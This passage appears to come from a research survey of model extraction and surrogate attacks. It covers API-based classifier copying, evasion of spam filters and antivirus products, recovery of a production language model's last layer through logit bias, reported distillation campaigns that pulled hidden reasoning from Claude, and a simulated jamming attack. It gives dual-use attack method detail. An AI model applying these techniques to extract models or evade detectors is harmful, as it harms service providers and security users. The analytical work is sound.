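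The loss can be worse for neural networks. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three neurons can fit a set of labelled examples. That is a worst-case result, and ordinary training often finds a good approximate fit, though without a guarantee. Carlini and colleagues also cite a proof about deep networks with random weights. It shows that if a learner sees only statistics of the target's behaviour and cannot query chosen points, what it can learn falls off exponentially with the network's depth. They note that the proof does not apply to an attacker who can choose its queries, but the jammer cannot choose them.

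The jammer does have some advantages. Query limits do not affect it, and it needs to predict well only on the traffic that occurs. Lowd and Meek left open what an attacker can learn by observation alone, and their polynomial bounds give no error rate for a jammer. That rate depends on how regular the traffic is and how closely the jammer's readings match the radio's.

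## Experiments on classifiers queried through an interface

Since the mid-2010s, anyone with an account has been able to send inputs to a classifier on a company's servers through an application programming interface, or API. The reply is a label, often with a score. Most experiments on copying such classifiers follow the same procedure:

1. Choose a first set of inputs, such as photographs, tweets or random points in the feature space.
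2. Send them to the target and record the answers.
3. Train a surrogate on the inputs and answers, and perhaps use it to choose more inputs for the target.
4. Measure the surrogate's fidelity on inputs kept out of its training.
5. Use the surrogate to plan a second attack, and count how often that attack works on the target.

Few experiments report results for both step 4 and step 5 on the same target, so it is often unclear how closely the copy must match the target for an attack to succeed.

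### Commercial prediction services in 2016

Tramèr and colleagues attacked models on Amazon Machine Learning and BigML, two services that trained models on a customer's data and answered queries for a fee. They uploaded public data sets to their own accounts, had the services train the models, and then queried the models through the ordinary interface to build surrogates. Every surrogate agreed with its target on all the inputs tested.

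| Service and model | Data set | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression | Digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Adult | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML, decision tree | German Credit | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML, decision tree | Steak Survey | 4,013 | 2,088 |

The attack on Amazon added one step to equation solving. By default, Amazon divided the range of each numerical feature into bins, and the attacker did not know the boundaries between them. Tramèr and colleagues found these boundaries by varying one feature at a time across its range and noting where the output jumped. Even with these extra queries, copying the Adult model cost 15 cents.

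Decision trees need a different method because their scores don't vary smoothly. A tree runs each input through a chain of tests on its features to a leaf, an end point that holds a label and a confidence value. If no other leaf has the same pair, the pair identifies the leaf. The attacker picks an input, changes one feature at a time, and uses bisection to find where the input moves to another leaf. Each such point reveals one of the tree's thresholds. If two leaves have the same label and confidence, however, the attacker can miss the threshold between them.

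BigML made decision trees easier to copy by accepting inputs with missing features. When the tree reached a split on a missing feature, it returned the answer stored at that point, so an attacker could reconstruct the tree from the top down. Tramèr and colleagues tried both complete and incomplete inputs on a public spam tree that had 219 leaves but only 78 distinct answers. Using incomplete inputs raised fidelity on test data from 87.2 to 99.7 per cent and cut the number of queries from 42,324 to 21,808.

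They also tested what an attacker could do with labels alone. In their most efficient strategy, adaptive retraining, the attacker trains a surrogate on random inputs, queries the target on the inputs the surrogate is least certain about, and then retrains the surrogate. For two-class linear models, this reached a fidelity above 99 per cent after an average of 827 queries, while Lowd and Meek's bisection took about 2,050. For neural networks, it was hardly better than choosing inputs at random, and a fidelity of about 99 per cent on test data took 108,200 queries per model.

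In one experiment, Tramèr and colleagues copied a model that recognised the faces of 40 people, then used the copy for a second attack, model inversion, to reconstruct the faces. Copying the model took 41,216 queries, and the reconstruction needed no further queries to the target. Reconstructing all 40 faces by querying the target directly would have taken around 800,000 queries.

### Evasion planned on a surrogate

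Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used surrogates to plan evasion, and let the attacker see only labels. Their attacker begins with a small set of images, for example ten of each handwritten digit, has the target label them, and trains a surrogate. It then makes a new image from each old one:

x_new = x + λ · sgn(∂F_c(x)/∂x)

Here F_c(x) is the surrogate's score for c, the label the target gave to x. The formula moves every pixel by a fixed step λ in whichever direction raises that score. Papernot and colleagues reason that the attacker most needs labels in the directions in which the output changes. When they queried random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn. The set of images doubles each round, so n starting images lead to n × 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds.

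To evade the target, the attacker changes an image with a similar step, of size ε, in the direction that increases the surrogate's error. Most of the reported results use an ε of 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which leaves the digits legible to people.

The first target was a neural network that the company MetaMind trained automatically on 50,000 handwritten digits uploaded by the researchers. It was 94.97 per cent accurate on ordinary images. A surrogate that started from 150 images in the same public collection was only 81.2 per cent accurate, yet the target misclassified 84.24 per cent of the images altered using that surrogate. A second surrogate started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It was 67 per cent accurate, and the target misclassified 78.72 per cent of the images altered using it. Papernot and colleagues report 6,400 queries, which fits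 the 100 drawn digits and six rounds. By the same formula, the better-known result of 84.24 per cent took 9,600 queries.

They repeated the attack on models that Amazon and Google had trained on the same digits. After 800 queries, altered images made using a logistic surrogate fooled Amazon's model 96.19 per cent of the time and Google's 88.94 per cent. With neural surrogates, the rates were 87.44 per cent for Amazon and 84.50 per cent for Google after 800 queries, and 96.78 and 97.17 per cent after 6,400. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, which may explain why a logistic surrogate worked so well against it with few queries.

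The surrogates were not close copies of their targets. In local tests on five kinds of classifier, they generally agreed with the target on 77 to 83 per cent of test images after ten rounds, and on fewer when the target was a decision tree. In another local test, on traffic signs, altered images from a surrogate with 60 per cent accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two surrogates with 71 per cent accuracy. For evasion, a surrogate mainly has to respond to small input changes as the target does, and Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of surrogates and targets were correlated.

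### A text classifier with 1,000 free calls a day

These services answered as many queries as the attacker paid for. In *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018) instead targeted a classifier that someone else had trained and that allowed only 1,000 calls a day on a free account. The classifier, offered by the text-analysis provider DatumBox, labelled texts as subjective or objective. The attacker knew neither its algorithm nor its training data.

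Shi and colleagues first collected labels for 10,000 tweets, which takes ten days at that rate. They described each tweet by how often it contained each of the 2,000 most common words, trained a surrogate neural network on half of the tweets and tested it on the other half. The surrogate disagreed with the target on 12.82 per cent of the tweets the target had labelled subjective and 12.88 per cent of those it had labelled objective.

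They then started again with only 200 labelled tweets, 100 for training and 100 for testing, and disagreement in the worse class rose to 33.78 per cent. To improve the surrogate with few extra queries, they ran new tweets through it and sent the target only those that scored close to the surrogate's threshold. For comparison, they trained another surrogate on the same number of randomly chosen tweets. The table gives the disagreement in the worse class.

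| Training labels | Added labels near the boundary | Added labels chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.78% | 33.78% |
| 324 | 28.38% | 31.08% |
| 679 | 24.32% | 30.77% |
| 1,107 | 19.23% | 31.08% |

Including the test tweets, the last row took 1,207 calls, slightly more than a day's allowance.

The gap in that row is less certain than the decimals suggest. All the surrogates in the table were tested on the same 100 tweets, and the percentages correspond to whole numbers of tweets only if the target had labelled 74 of them subjective and 26 objective. The 19.23 per cent is therefore 5 tweets out of 26. Over both classes, the surrogate trained on chosen labels disagreed with the target on 19 tweets, and the one trained on random labels on 31. If the two surrogates had been tested on separate sets of 100 tweets, the difference of 12 would have a margin of error of about 12. Testing both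 on the same tweets usually narrows the margin, but by how much depends on how many errors they share, which Shi and colleagues do not report. They also tuned the networks to minimise disagreement on the test tweets, so all the disagreement figures are probably somewhat too low.

The random surrogate did surprisingly badly. With 1,107 labels, it agreed with the target on 69 tweets, while labeling every tweet subjective would have agreed on 74, though on none of the objective ones. Active selection was also not very strict. The attacker sent the target 1,007 of the 2,000 candidate tweets, so "close to the threshold" meant roughly the closer half. Active selection probably helped, since its advantage grew at each step, but a larger test set might well show a smaller effect.

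Shi and colleagues propose evading the target by sending it texts that the surrogate scores close to its threshold, since the target is most likely to misclassify those. They report no success rate because the attacker does not know the true labels. They could have asked people to label a sample, but they did not, so the evasion attack remains untested.

Shi and colleagues report a poisoning result for a service that retrains on corrections sent in by users. The attacker runs 1,000 new texts through the surrogate, picks the 5 per cent with the highest scores and the 5 per cent with the lowest, and submits them with their labels reversed. After retraining, the classifier's labels differed from its earlier ones on 48 per cent of the texts, about the rate expected from random guessing, which is a very large effect for 100 false labels. Shi and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the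 retrained classifier, so the figure cannot be taken as a result about DatumBox's own model. They also give no figure for reversing the labels of 100 randomly chosen texts, which would show how much the surrogate contributed.

### Evasion with and without a surrogate

An attacker who only wants to get inputs accepted may not need a surrogate. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) compares two strategies, only one of which trains a surrogate. In both, the attacker knows the number, type and range of the features and can make 1,000 queries, each answered "accept" or "reject". The attacker then generates 2,000 attack inputs, and the evasion rate is the share that the target accepts.

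The anchor points attack starts from one accepted input and uses no surrogate. The attacker makes random changes to inputs known to be accepted, searching more widely when many queries succeed. The accepted inputs become the anchor points. To generate an attack input, the attacker slightly alters two anchor points and picks a random point on the line between them.

In the reverse engineering attack, the attacker starts with one accepted and one rejected input. The attacker queries points near the midpoint between inputs of opposite classes, shifting them sideways to spread the queries along the boundary. The attacker then trains a linear surrogate on the answers, searches it instead of the target for accepted inputs, and uses it to check attack inputs before sending them.

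Sethi and Kantardzic ran both attacks on ten data sets, including spam (Spambase), network intrusions (KDD99) and mouse movements used to tell people from bots. The averages below are computed from the rates they published for each data set.

| Target model | Anchor points: average | Anchor points: lowest | Reverse engineering: average | Reverse engineering: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98% | 93% | 91% | 71% |
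| Nearest neighbours | 97% | 89% | 93% | 78% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 93% | 48% | 86% | 50% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 8% | 62% | 11% |
| Random forest | 90% | 62% | 73% | 27% |

Both attacks nearly failed on the decision tree for spam. The tree used only a few of the 57 features, and random changes spread over all 57 mostly missed those few. On Google's prediction service, the evasion rate was 97 per cent or more for both attacks on all three security data sets. The spam surrogate in that test had an accuracy of only 48.1 per cent on the original data, but the target still accepted every attack input.

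That result reflects the measure more than the surrogate. The attack inputs are points in the feature space that need not correspond to a working spam message or intrusion, so the task is easier than that of a spammer with a particular message to deliver. If the target accepts most of that space, almost any point counts as a success. On two of the ten data sets, the linear target accepted 99 per cent of the anchor points attack's exploratory queries, before the actual attack had begun.

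The surrogate mainly helped the attacker by letting it spread its inputs over a larger region without using more queries, which makes the inputs harder to block one by one. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated a blacklist that also caught near-copies of earlier attack inputs. It stopped 45 per cent of the anchor points attack on average, but none of the reverse engineering attack on eight of the ten data sets.

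### Where the queries come from

The surrogate attacks so far reduce the number of queries by active selection, in which the attacker uses the surrogate trained on earlier answers to choose the next queries. This helped considerably with linear models and probably with DatumBox, but hardly at all with the neural networks tested by Tramèr and colleagues. Papernot and colleagues cut the number further, from 6,400 to 2,000, by extending only a random sample of their images in the later rounds. The success rate of the neural surrogate against Amazon fell only from 96.78 to 95.68 per cent. A practical drawback of active selection is that the attacker has to wait for each round of answers before choosing the next queries.

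The attacker can also query with unlabelled public data. Knockoff Nets, an attack published by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz in 2019, does this for image classifiers. As *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes it, the attacker does not know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. The attacker sends the target a sample of ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and receives the full list of class probabilities for each one. The attacker then adjusts a network pretrained on a general image task to reproduce those probabilities. The targets included classifiers of bird species and indoor scenes, so many of the photographs belonged to none of the target's classes. These photographs are still informative. If a bird classifier scores a photograph of a car as 60 per cent one species and 30 per cent another, the attacker learns something about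 how the classifier weighs shapes and colours.

According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), Atli and colleagues tested Knockoff Nets on five complex targets and found that it worked well even when the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's, provided that both were built on pre-trained general-purpose networks. Part of the attack's success may therefore come from what the two networks had in common before the first query.

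An attacker without suitable data can generate it. In data-free extraction, a generator network produces images for the target to label. The surrogate learns to match the target's outputs, while the generator learns to produce images on which the surrogate's outputs still differ from the target's. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) reports a surrogate that was 95.2 per cent accurate on photographs of house numbers. The attack used 2 million queries, and was allowed 20 million for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

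The method saves the attacker data but requires a great many queries. Under DatumBox's limit of 1,000 free calls a day, 2 million queries would take more than five years and 20 million about 55. At 50 cents per 1,000, the minimum price Google set in 2016 for predictions from a customer's model, they would cost $1,000 and $10,000. Later work has tried to reduce the number of queries. *CaBaGe* (2024), which uses several generators and balances the classes they produce, was tested on seven image data sets with two budgets, at most 2 million queries and more than 8 million. Even the smaller budget is a few hundred times the 6,400 queries that Papernot and colleagues used on their much simpler targets. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) continued research on the method, and *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) re-examines which factors earlier work on model stealing had overstated or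 understated.

### Accuracy without fidelity

Papers on Knockoff Nets and data-free extraction mostly judge a surrogate by its accuracy. *CaBaGe* does so to allow comparison with earlier work, and reports its fidelity results in a supplement. Accuracy is the right measure for an attacker who wants a working classifier without paying for the training data, but it can mislead one who wants to predict the target's mistakes. If a spam filter and its surrogate each misclassify a different 100 of 1,000 messages, both are 90 per cent accurate. But the surrogate's fidelity is only 80 per cent, because the two disagree on 200 messages, and it reproduces none of the filter's errors.

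Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, designed separate attacks for accuracy and fidelity. For accuracy, they trained a surrogate on the target's answers, using 16 times fewer queries than existing methods. Their largest target was an image classifier trained on a billion proprietary images, and they queried it with part of a public set of 1.3 million. They argue that a surrogate trained this way cannot reach very high fidelity, so for fidelity they recovered the weights directly. This worked for networks with two layers and needed very precise outputs.

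As a worst case, Jagielski and colleagues construct small two-layer networks that return zero for all but a tiny fraction of inputs. With 256 possible values per feature, as in a digital image, a network with nine hidden neurons can return a non-zero answer for only about one input in 17 million, and an attacker may need about that many queries to find such an input. A surrogate that always returned zero would look perfect in almost any test. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that checking whether two networks agree on every input is NP-hard, even when both networks' weights are known.

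Such networks are artificial, but the choice of test inputs also matters for ordinary ones. Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker who plans to evade the target cares about altered inputs, and so should test the surrogate on them. They expect attacks to transfer better from a surrogate with higher fidelity. The traffic-sign result of Papernot and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because they compared surrogates by accuracy rather than fidelity. To settle the point, an experiment would have to vary fidelity on altered inputs and measure how often the resulting attacks succeed.

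### Targets chosen by the experimenters

Tramèr, Papernot and Sethi each attacked commercially hosted models trained on data that the experimenters had uploaded. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in Papernot's experiment was meant for customers' own data, whereas Google had trained its Cloud Vision service on many of its own images. The successful attacks show that the interfaces returned enough information to copy a model, but not how many queries it would take to copy a large model trained on private data.

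The experimenters also knew that the inputs were handwritten digits or network connections, how many classes there were, and what range each feature had. Papernot and colleagues tested part of this advantage by replacing images from the public collection with their own drawings. The success rate fell by less than six percentage points, but they still knew that the target classified digits. Digits are also an easy case, because every image has the same small size and a plain background, and 100 examples cover the classes reasonably well. Knockoff Nets assumes much less about the task, but its attacker receives full probabilities, which a security product may not need to return.

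Of the targets, DatumBox is the closest to a classifier unknown to the attacker, but the attacker still knew from the service's description what the two labels meant. It is also the only target on which evasion was not measured.

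## Tests and reported cases involving security products and commercial AI services

In most of the experiments on online classifiers, the researchers supplied the target's training data themselves. For products in everyday use, the evidence comes from researchers' tests of a mail filter, several antivirus scanners and some of OpenAI's language models, and from AI companies' reports that competitors copied their models on a large scale. Outsiders can examine the methods of the tests, but only the companies hold the logs behind their reports. All of these targets are software or online services, not radios.

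### A mail filter that revealed its scores

In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security copied the spam scoring of Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial mail filter. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces a case study from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the researchers then used what they learned from the copy to get messages past the live filter.

Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into a message header, which mail programs normally hide. Customers used this header to see how their mail had scored. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how an outsider could see it too. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist and the filter passed the message on, the customer's mail server could return it as undeliverable with the header still attached. The sender then had a numerical score for a text they had chosen. With enough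 texts and their scores, an attacker can train a surrogate and work out which words improve the score.

The flaw has an entry in the CVE list, the public register of software vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* covers versions up to 8 September 2019 and describes an exploratory attack in which the attacker collects scores to build a "copy-cat" model, then uses insights from it to write emails that score well. Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The code accompanying this rating records a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it covers the leaked scores but not the spam they might help deliver. It also marks the report as confirmed and working exploit code as available.

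Proofpoint thus accepted that the copying worked, but disputed its value to an attacker. Its best argument is that the leaked score, "mlxlogscore", was an interim result that the product did not use directly to block spam. A surrogate trained on it predicts only one input to the filter's decision, so a message that scores well may still be blocked because of the others. Proofpoint added that the vast majority of its customers also used a second engine, which updates its scoring in real time for each recipient separately. An attacker could learn little about that engine from a copy trained on mail to invalid addresses. Proofpoint's argument that it updates its spam rules every five minutes is weaker, because frequent updates could leave the scores of most words almost unchanged.

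The CVE description and Proofpoint's reply don't include the copy's fidelity or the share of crafted messages that were delivered, so the case shows that outsiders could copy part of a deployed filter, but not how much a spammer would have gained. Customers could stop the leak by rejecting mail to unknown addresses or by removing the header, which Proofpoint says had no effect on filtering.

### Antivirus products

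An antivirus scanner usually tells its user only whether a file is malicious, so the attacker has to work from labels. But anyone can buy the product and scan files on a private machine. The attacker also has to keep the malware working, which isn't necessary in experiments on points in a feature space.

Some detection rules have been simple enough to recover without a machine-learning surrogate. *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016) examined four commercial products and found signatures that relied on short byte patterns in a program's code or resources. Someone who knows such a pattern can remove it from malware or insert it into a harmless file so that the scanner raises a false alarm. Inserting the pattern would be an exploratory availability attack, a category for which Barreno and colleagues had only hypothetical examples.

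Later products added machine learning. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) tested a black-box evasion attack called MalGuise on five products, using 1,000 randomly chosen malware samples. MalGuise modifies blocks of a program's code, in part by adding instructions that don't change what the program does.

| Product | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| MS-ATP (Microsoft) | 70.63% |
| McAfee | 48.81% |
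| Comodo | 36.00% |
| ClamAV | 31.94% |
| Kaspersky | 11.29% |

Most of these percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of files out of 1,000, so they were probably calculated only on the samples that each product had detected before modification. Their margins of error may therefore be wider than they would be for 1,000 files. Every successful file had fewer than six modified blocks, and for McAfee, Comodo and ClamAV, more than 90 per cent had only one.

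These evasion rates do not measure how closely an attacker could copy any of the products, but the experiment suggests why an attacker might want a copy to test changes on first. The researchers limited the test to 1,000 samples because the commercial products scanned files much more slowly than the research models did.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, describes an espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia. The group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, modify and rebuild it until they no longer did. This is an exploratory attack in the 2010 sense, but the report does not mention a surrogate or give the number of attempts or the success rate.

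### The last layer of a production language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The methods that recover every weight of a small ReLU network do not work on these models because an attacker cannot change a token by a tiny amount to measure a slope, and because the models are much larger and contain components that those methods cannot handle. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore worked backwards from the output and recovered only the last layer.

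That layer computes

z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, and g(p) is a list of h numbers that the rest of the model computes from p. W is a matrix of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and z contains one score per token, called a logit. The model then converts the logits into probabilities. The hidden dimension, h, is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the LLaMA models, for example, h is between 4,096 and 8,192, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

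The attack relies on this difference in size. Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, and three prompts give these logits:

| Prompt | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

The third row is the second minus the first. Every further answer will also be a combination of the first two, so the attacker can infer that h is 2. The table also shows how the rows of W are related. The logit of C is always the sum of those of A and B, and the logit of D is always twice that of A minus that of B. The attacker can recover W only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix, because many combinations of W and g(p) produce the same logits.

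Real answers contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact combination of the others. The attacker measures how much each independent direction contributes to the answers and looks for the point where the contributions suddenly drop to almost nothing. The attack was tested on six open models whose dimensions were already known, and for five of them the estimate was within one of the correct number. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768. Carlini and colleagues found that this model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

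Commercial services did not return all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A large bias B lifts an unlikely token i into the top five. If R is the token that was already the most likely, the two log-probabilities are

y_i = z_i + B − L and y_R = z_R − L

where L is the same normalising term in both. Subtracting gives z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B, and L cancels out. Each query reveals four logits relative to R in this way. To find a hidden dimension of 2,048, the attacker needs the logits of slightly more than 2,048 tokens on slightly more than 2,048 prompts, or about a million queries.

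With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models. They carried out the full extraction on two. For the other three, they only estimated its cost, so that the weights would stay secure.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
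| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The result is unusually reliable for a test on a commercial service because the owner checked the answers against the real models.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested, among other options, refusing requests that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, because the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. Without log-probabilities, an attacker can still adjust the biases and watch which token the model chooses, but the best such method took 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. All versions of the attack need the logit bias, so removing it would stop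 them, but customers who use it to control the model's output would lose that option.

The recovered layer is of limited use. Its width gives some indication of the model's total size, but Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the layers before it and no immediate practical consequences. Without g(p), the layer cannot predict any of the model's answers, so an attacker cannot use it as a surrogate to plan an attack. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) mentions other attacks that have extracted isolated parts of language models, including prompts and the decoding algorithm, which selects a token from the probabilities.

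### What providers reported about distillation

A competitor can acquire a language model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that collect answers from another company's model in bulk, against its terms of service.

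In January 2025, OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used its data without permission to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the letter described Chinese firms that used third-party services to get around access restrictions and combined several stages of data generation, cleaning and training.

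Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, beginning with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* in February 2026. All the numbers below are Anthropic's own counts of exchanges with Claude. The June figure comes from a letter to two US senators.

| Published | Accused company | Period of activity | Exchanges claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 |
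| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | not stated | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
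| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods and cannot be added together. In September, Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no volumes.

The exchanges served different purposes, so the counts do not equal the number of training examples. Most of those attributed to Zhipu, for instance, cleaned up reasoning text it had already collected. The campaigns commonly sought such text. A student model can learn much more from step-by-step reasoning than from the answer alone, which is partly why Anthropic conceals or summarises Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered hidden reasoning by reusing references to it in new sessions.

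Per-account limits would have done little to prevent this. Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak of the Alibaba campaign. That is about 850 a day per account, fewer than the 1,000 free daily calls that DatumBox allowed Shi and colleagues.

Some companies did not need to send their own queries. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediary services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. In that case SenseTime was an observer, at least for that part of its data, and a provider watching for suspicious accounts would have seen only the ordinary users. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also describes the purchase of conversations as hard to stop.

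### Evidence and replies

In its February post, Anthropic bases its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. It says that metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions or the counts. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies, and it uses the campaigns to defend export controls, which it favours.

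Three US agencies made similar accusations in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the targets. It estimates the total only roughly, at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. The advisory gives the accusations government backing, but it may not be independent confirmation, since Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities.

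Some of the advisory's dates are also impossible as written. It says DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. These include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 later for other models, but the advisory does not make that distinction. It also calls distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, a causal claim that counts of exchanges cannot establish.

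TechInformed reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the accusations. As of June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce, who responded to the US advisory by calling the allegations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. The ministry had said in July that many US companies distilled Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that one US company, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. In its reply,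 the ministry defended distillation in general but did not address the fraudulent accounts, the more concrete part of Anthropic's case.

### Copying abilities and preparing an attack

The distillation campaigns and the Proofpoint case both involve training a model on a target's answers. The researchers who copied Proofpoint's scoring needed fidelity, meaning close agreement with the original, whereas a company that distils Claude to get a model that writes good code needs accuracy. It can therefore mix answers from several teachers, as the US agencies say DeepSeek and Moonshot did. Distillation harms the provider commercially as soon as the student becomes a competitor, without any second attack.

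A distilled model might still help someone plan an attack on its teacher, because attacks can transfer between models. None of the campaigns in Anthropic's two reports involved such planning, and the reports do not measure how closely any student model matches Claude.

Zhipu's case is the closest to an attack. Anthropic says that Zhipu's researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises, had another US company's leading model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. They had first tried Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. By this account, they wanted to train a student model that was better at hacking. Such a model could be used against any vulnerable software, even if its decision rule did not resemble either teacher's.

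## Simulations of a jammer that learns when a radio will transmit

An attacker can't send inputs to a radio through a public interface, so a jammer has to learn from what it overhears. In *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks*, Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi (2018) simulated such a jammer, which used a neural network as its surrogate for the radio's decision rule. In their main test, the jammer cut the radio's throughput from 0.766 to 0.050 packets received per slot.

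### The simulated network

The network has four nodes that share one channel and sit at the corners of a square with sides of 10 units. The receiver and a background source, whose traffic the transmitter has to avoid, are at the two corners next to the transmitter. The jammer is at the corner opposite the transmitter, about 14 units from it and 10 units from each of the other two nodes.

Every node transmits at the same power, and received power falls with the square of the distance. On average, the receiver gets a signal 10 times as strong as the noise, and it needs a signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) of at least 3 to receive a packet. On an idle channel, the SINR is 10 / 1 = 10. If the background source is active, it adds interference 5 times as strong as the noise, so the SINR drops to 10 / (1 + 5), or about 1.7, and the packet usually fails. If the jammer transmits instead,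 its interference is 10 times as strong as the noise, and the SINR drops to 10 / (1 + 10), or about 0.9. These figures use average signal strengths, but the simulation also varies the strengths at random.

Packets reach the background source at random, on average one every five slots, and wait in a queue. Once the source starts transmitting, it continues until the queue is empty, so long bursts tend to follow long silences. Whether the channel is busy therefore depends partly on the past, and both the transmitter and the jammer base their predictions on their last ten power readings.

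The transmitter has its own neural network, which classifies each slot as idle or busy. In a test of 500 slots, it made no errors. The transmitter sent a packet in each of the 400 idle slots, and 383 arrived. The other 17 failed because of random variations in the channel.

### What the jammer learns

During the learning period, the jammer transmits nothing. For each slot, it records its last ten power readings and whether it heard an ACK, and it trains its network on 500 such examples. Once the attack begins, it predicts from the power readings alone whether an ACK would follow, and it jams the slot if it predicts one.

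The jammer's task differs from ordinary model extraction because the jammer cannot choose its inputs, measures them from its own position, and labels them by whether packets get through instead of whether the channel is idle. Erpek and colleagues point out that even an exact copy of the transmitter's classifier would not reliably give the jammer the same outputs, because the jammer would run it on different readings. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, a review by Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), describes such training data as imperfect by default, since they reach the attacker through a noisy channel.

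In this simulation, however, there was little to copy, because the transmitter's classifier made no errors and the transmitter sent a packet exactly when the background source was silent. A jammer that could recognise the background source could predict packets without learning anything particular to the transmitter's neural network. The jammer was also as close to the source as the transmitter was.

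### The damage over 500 slots

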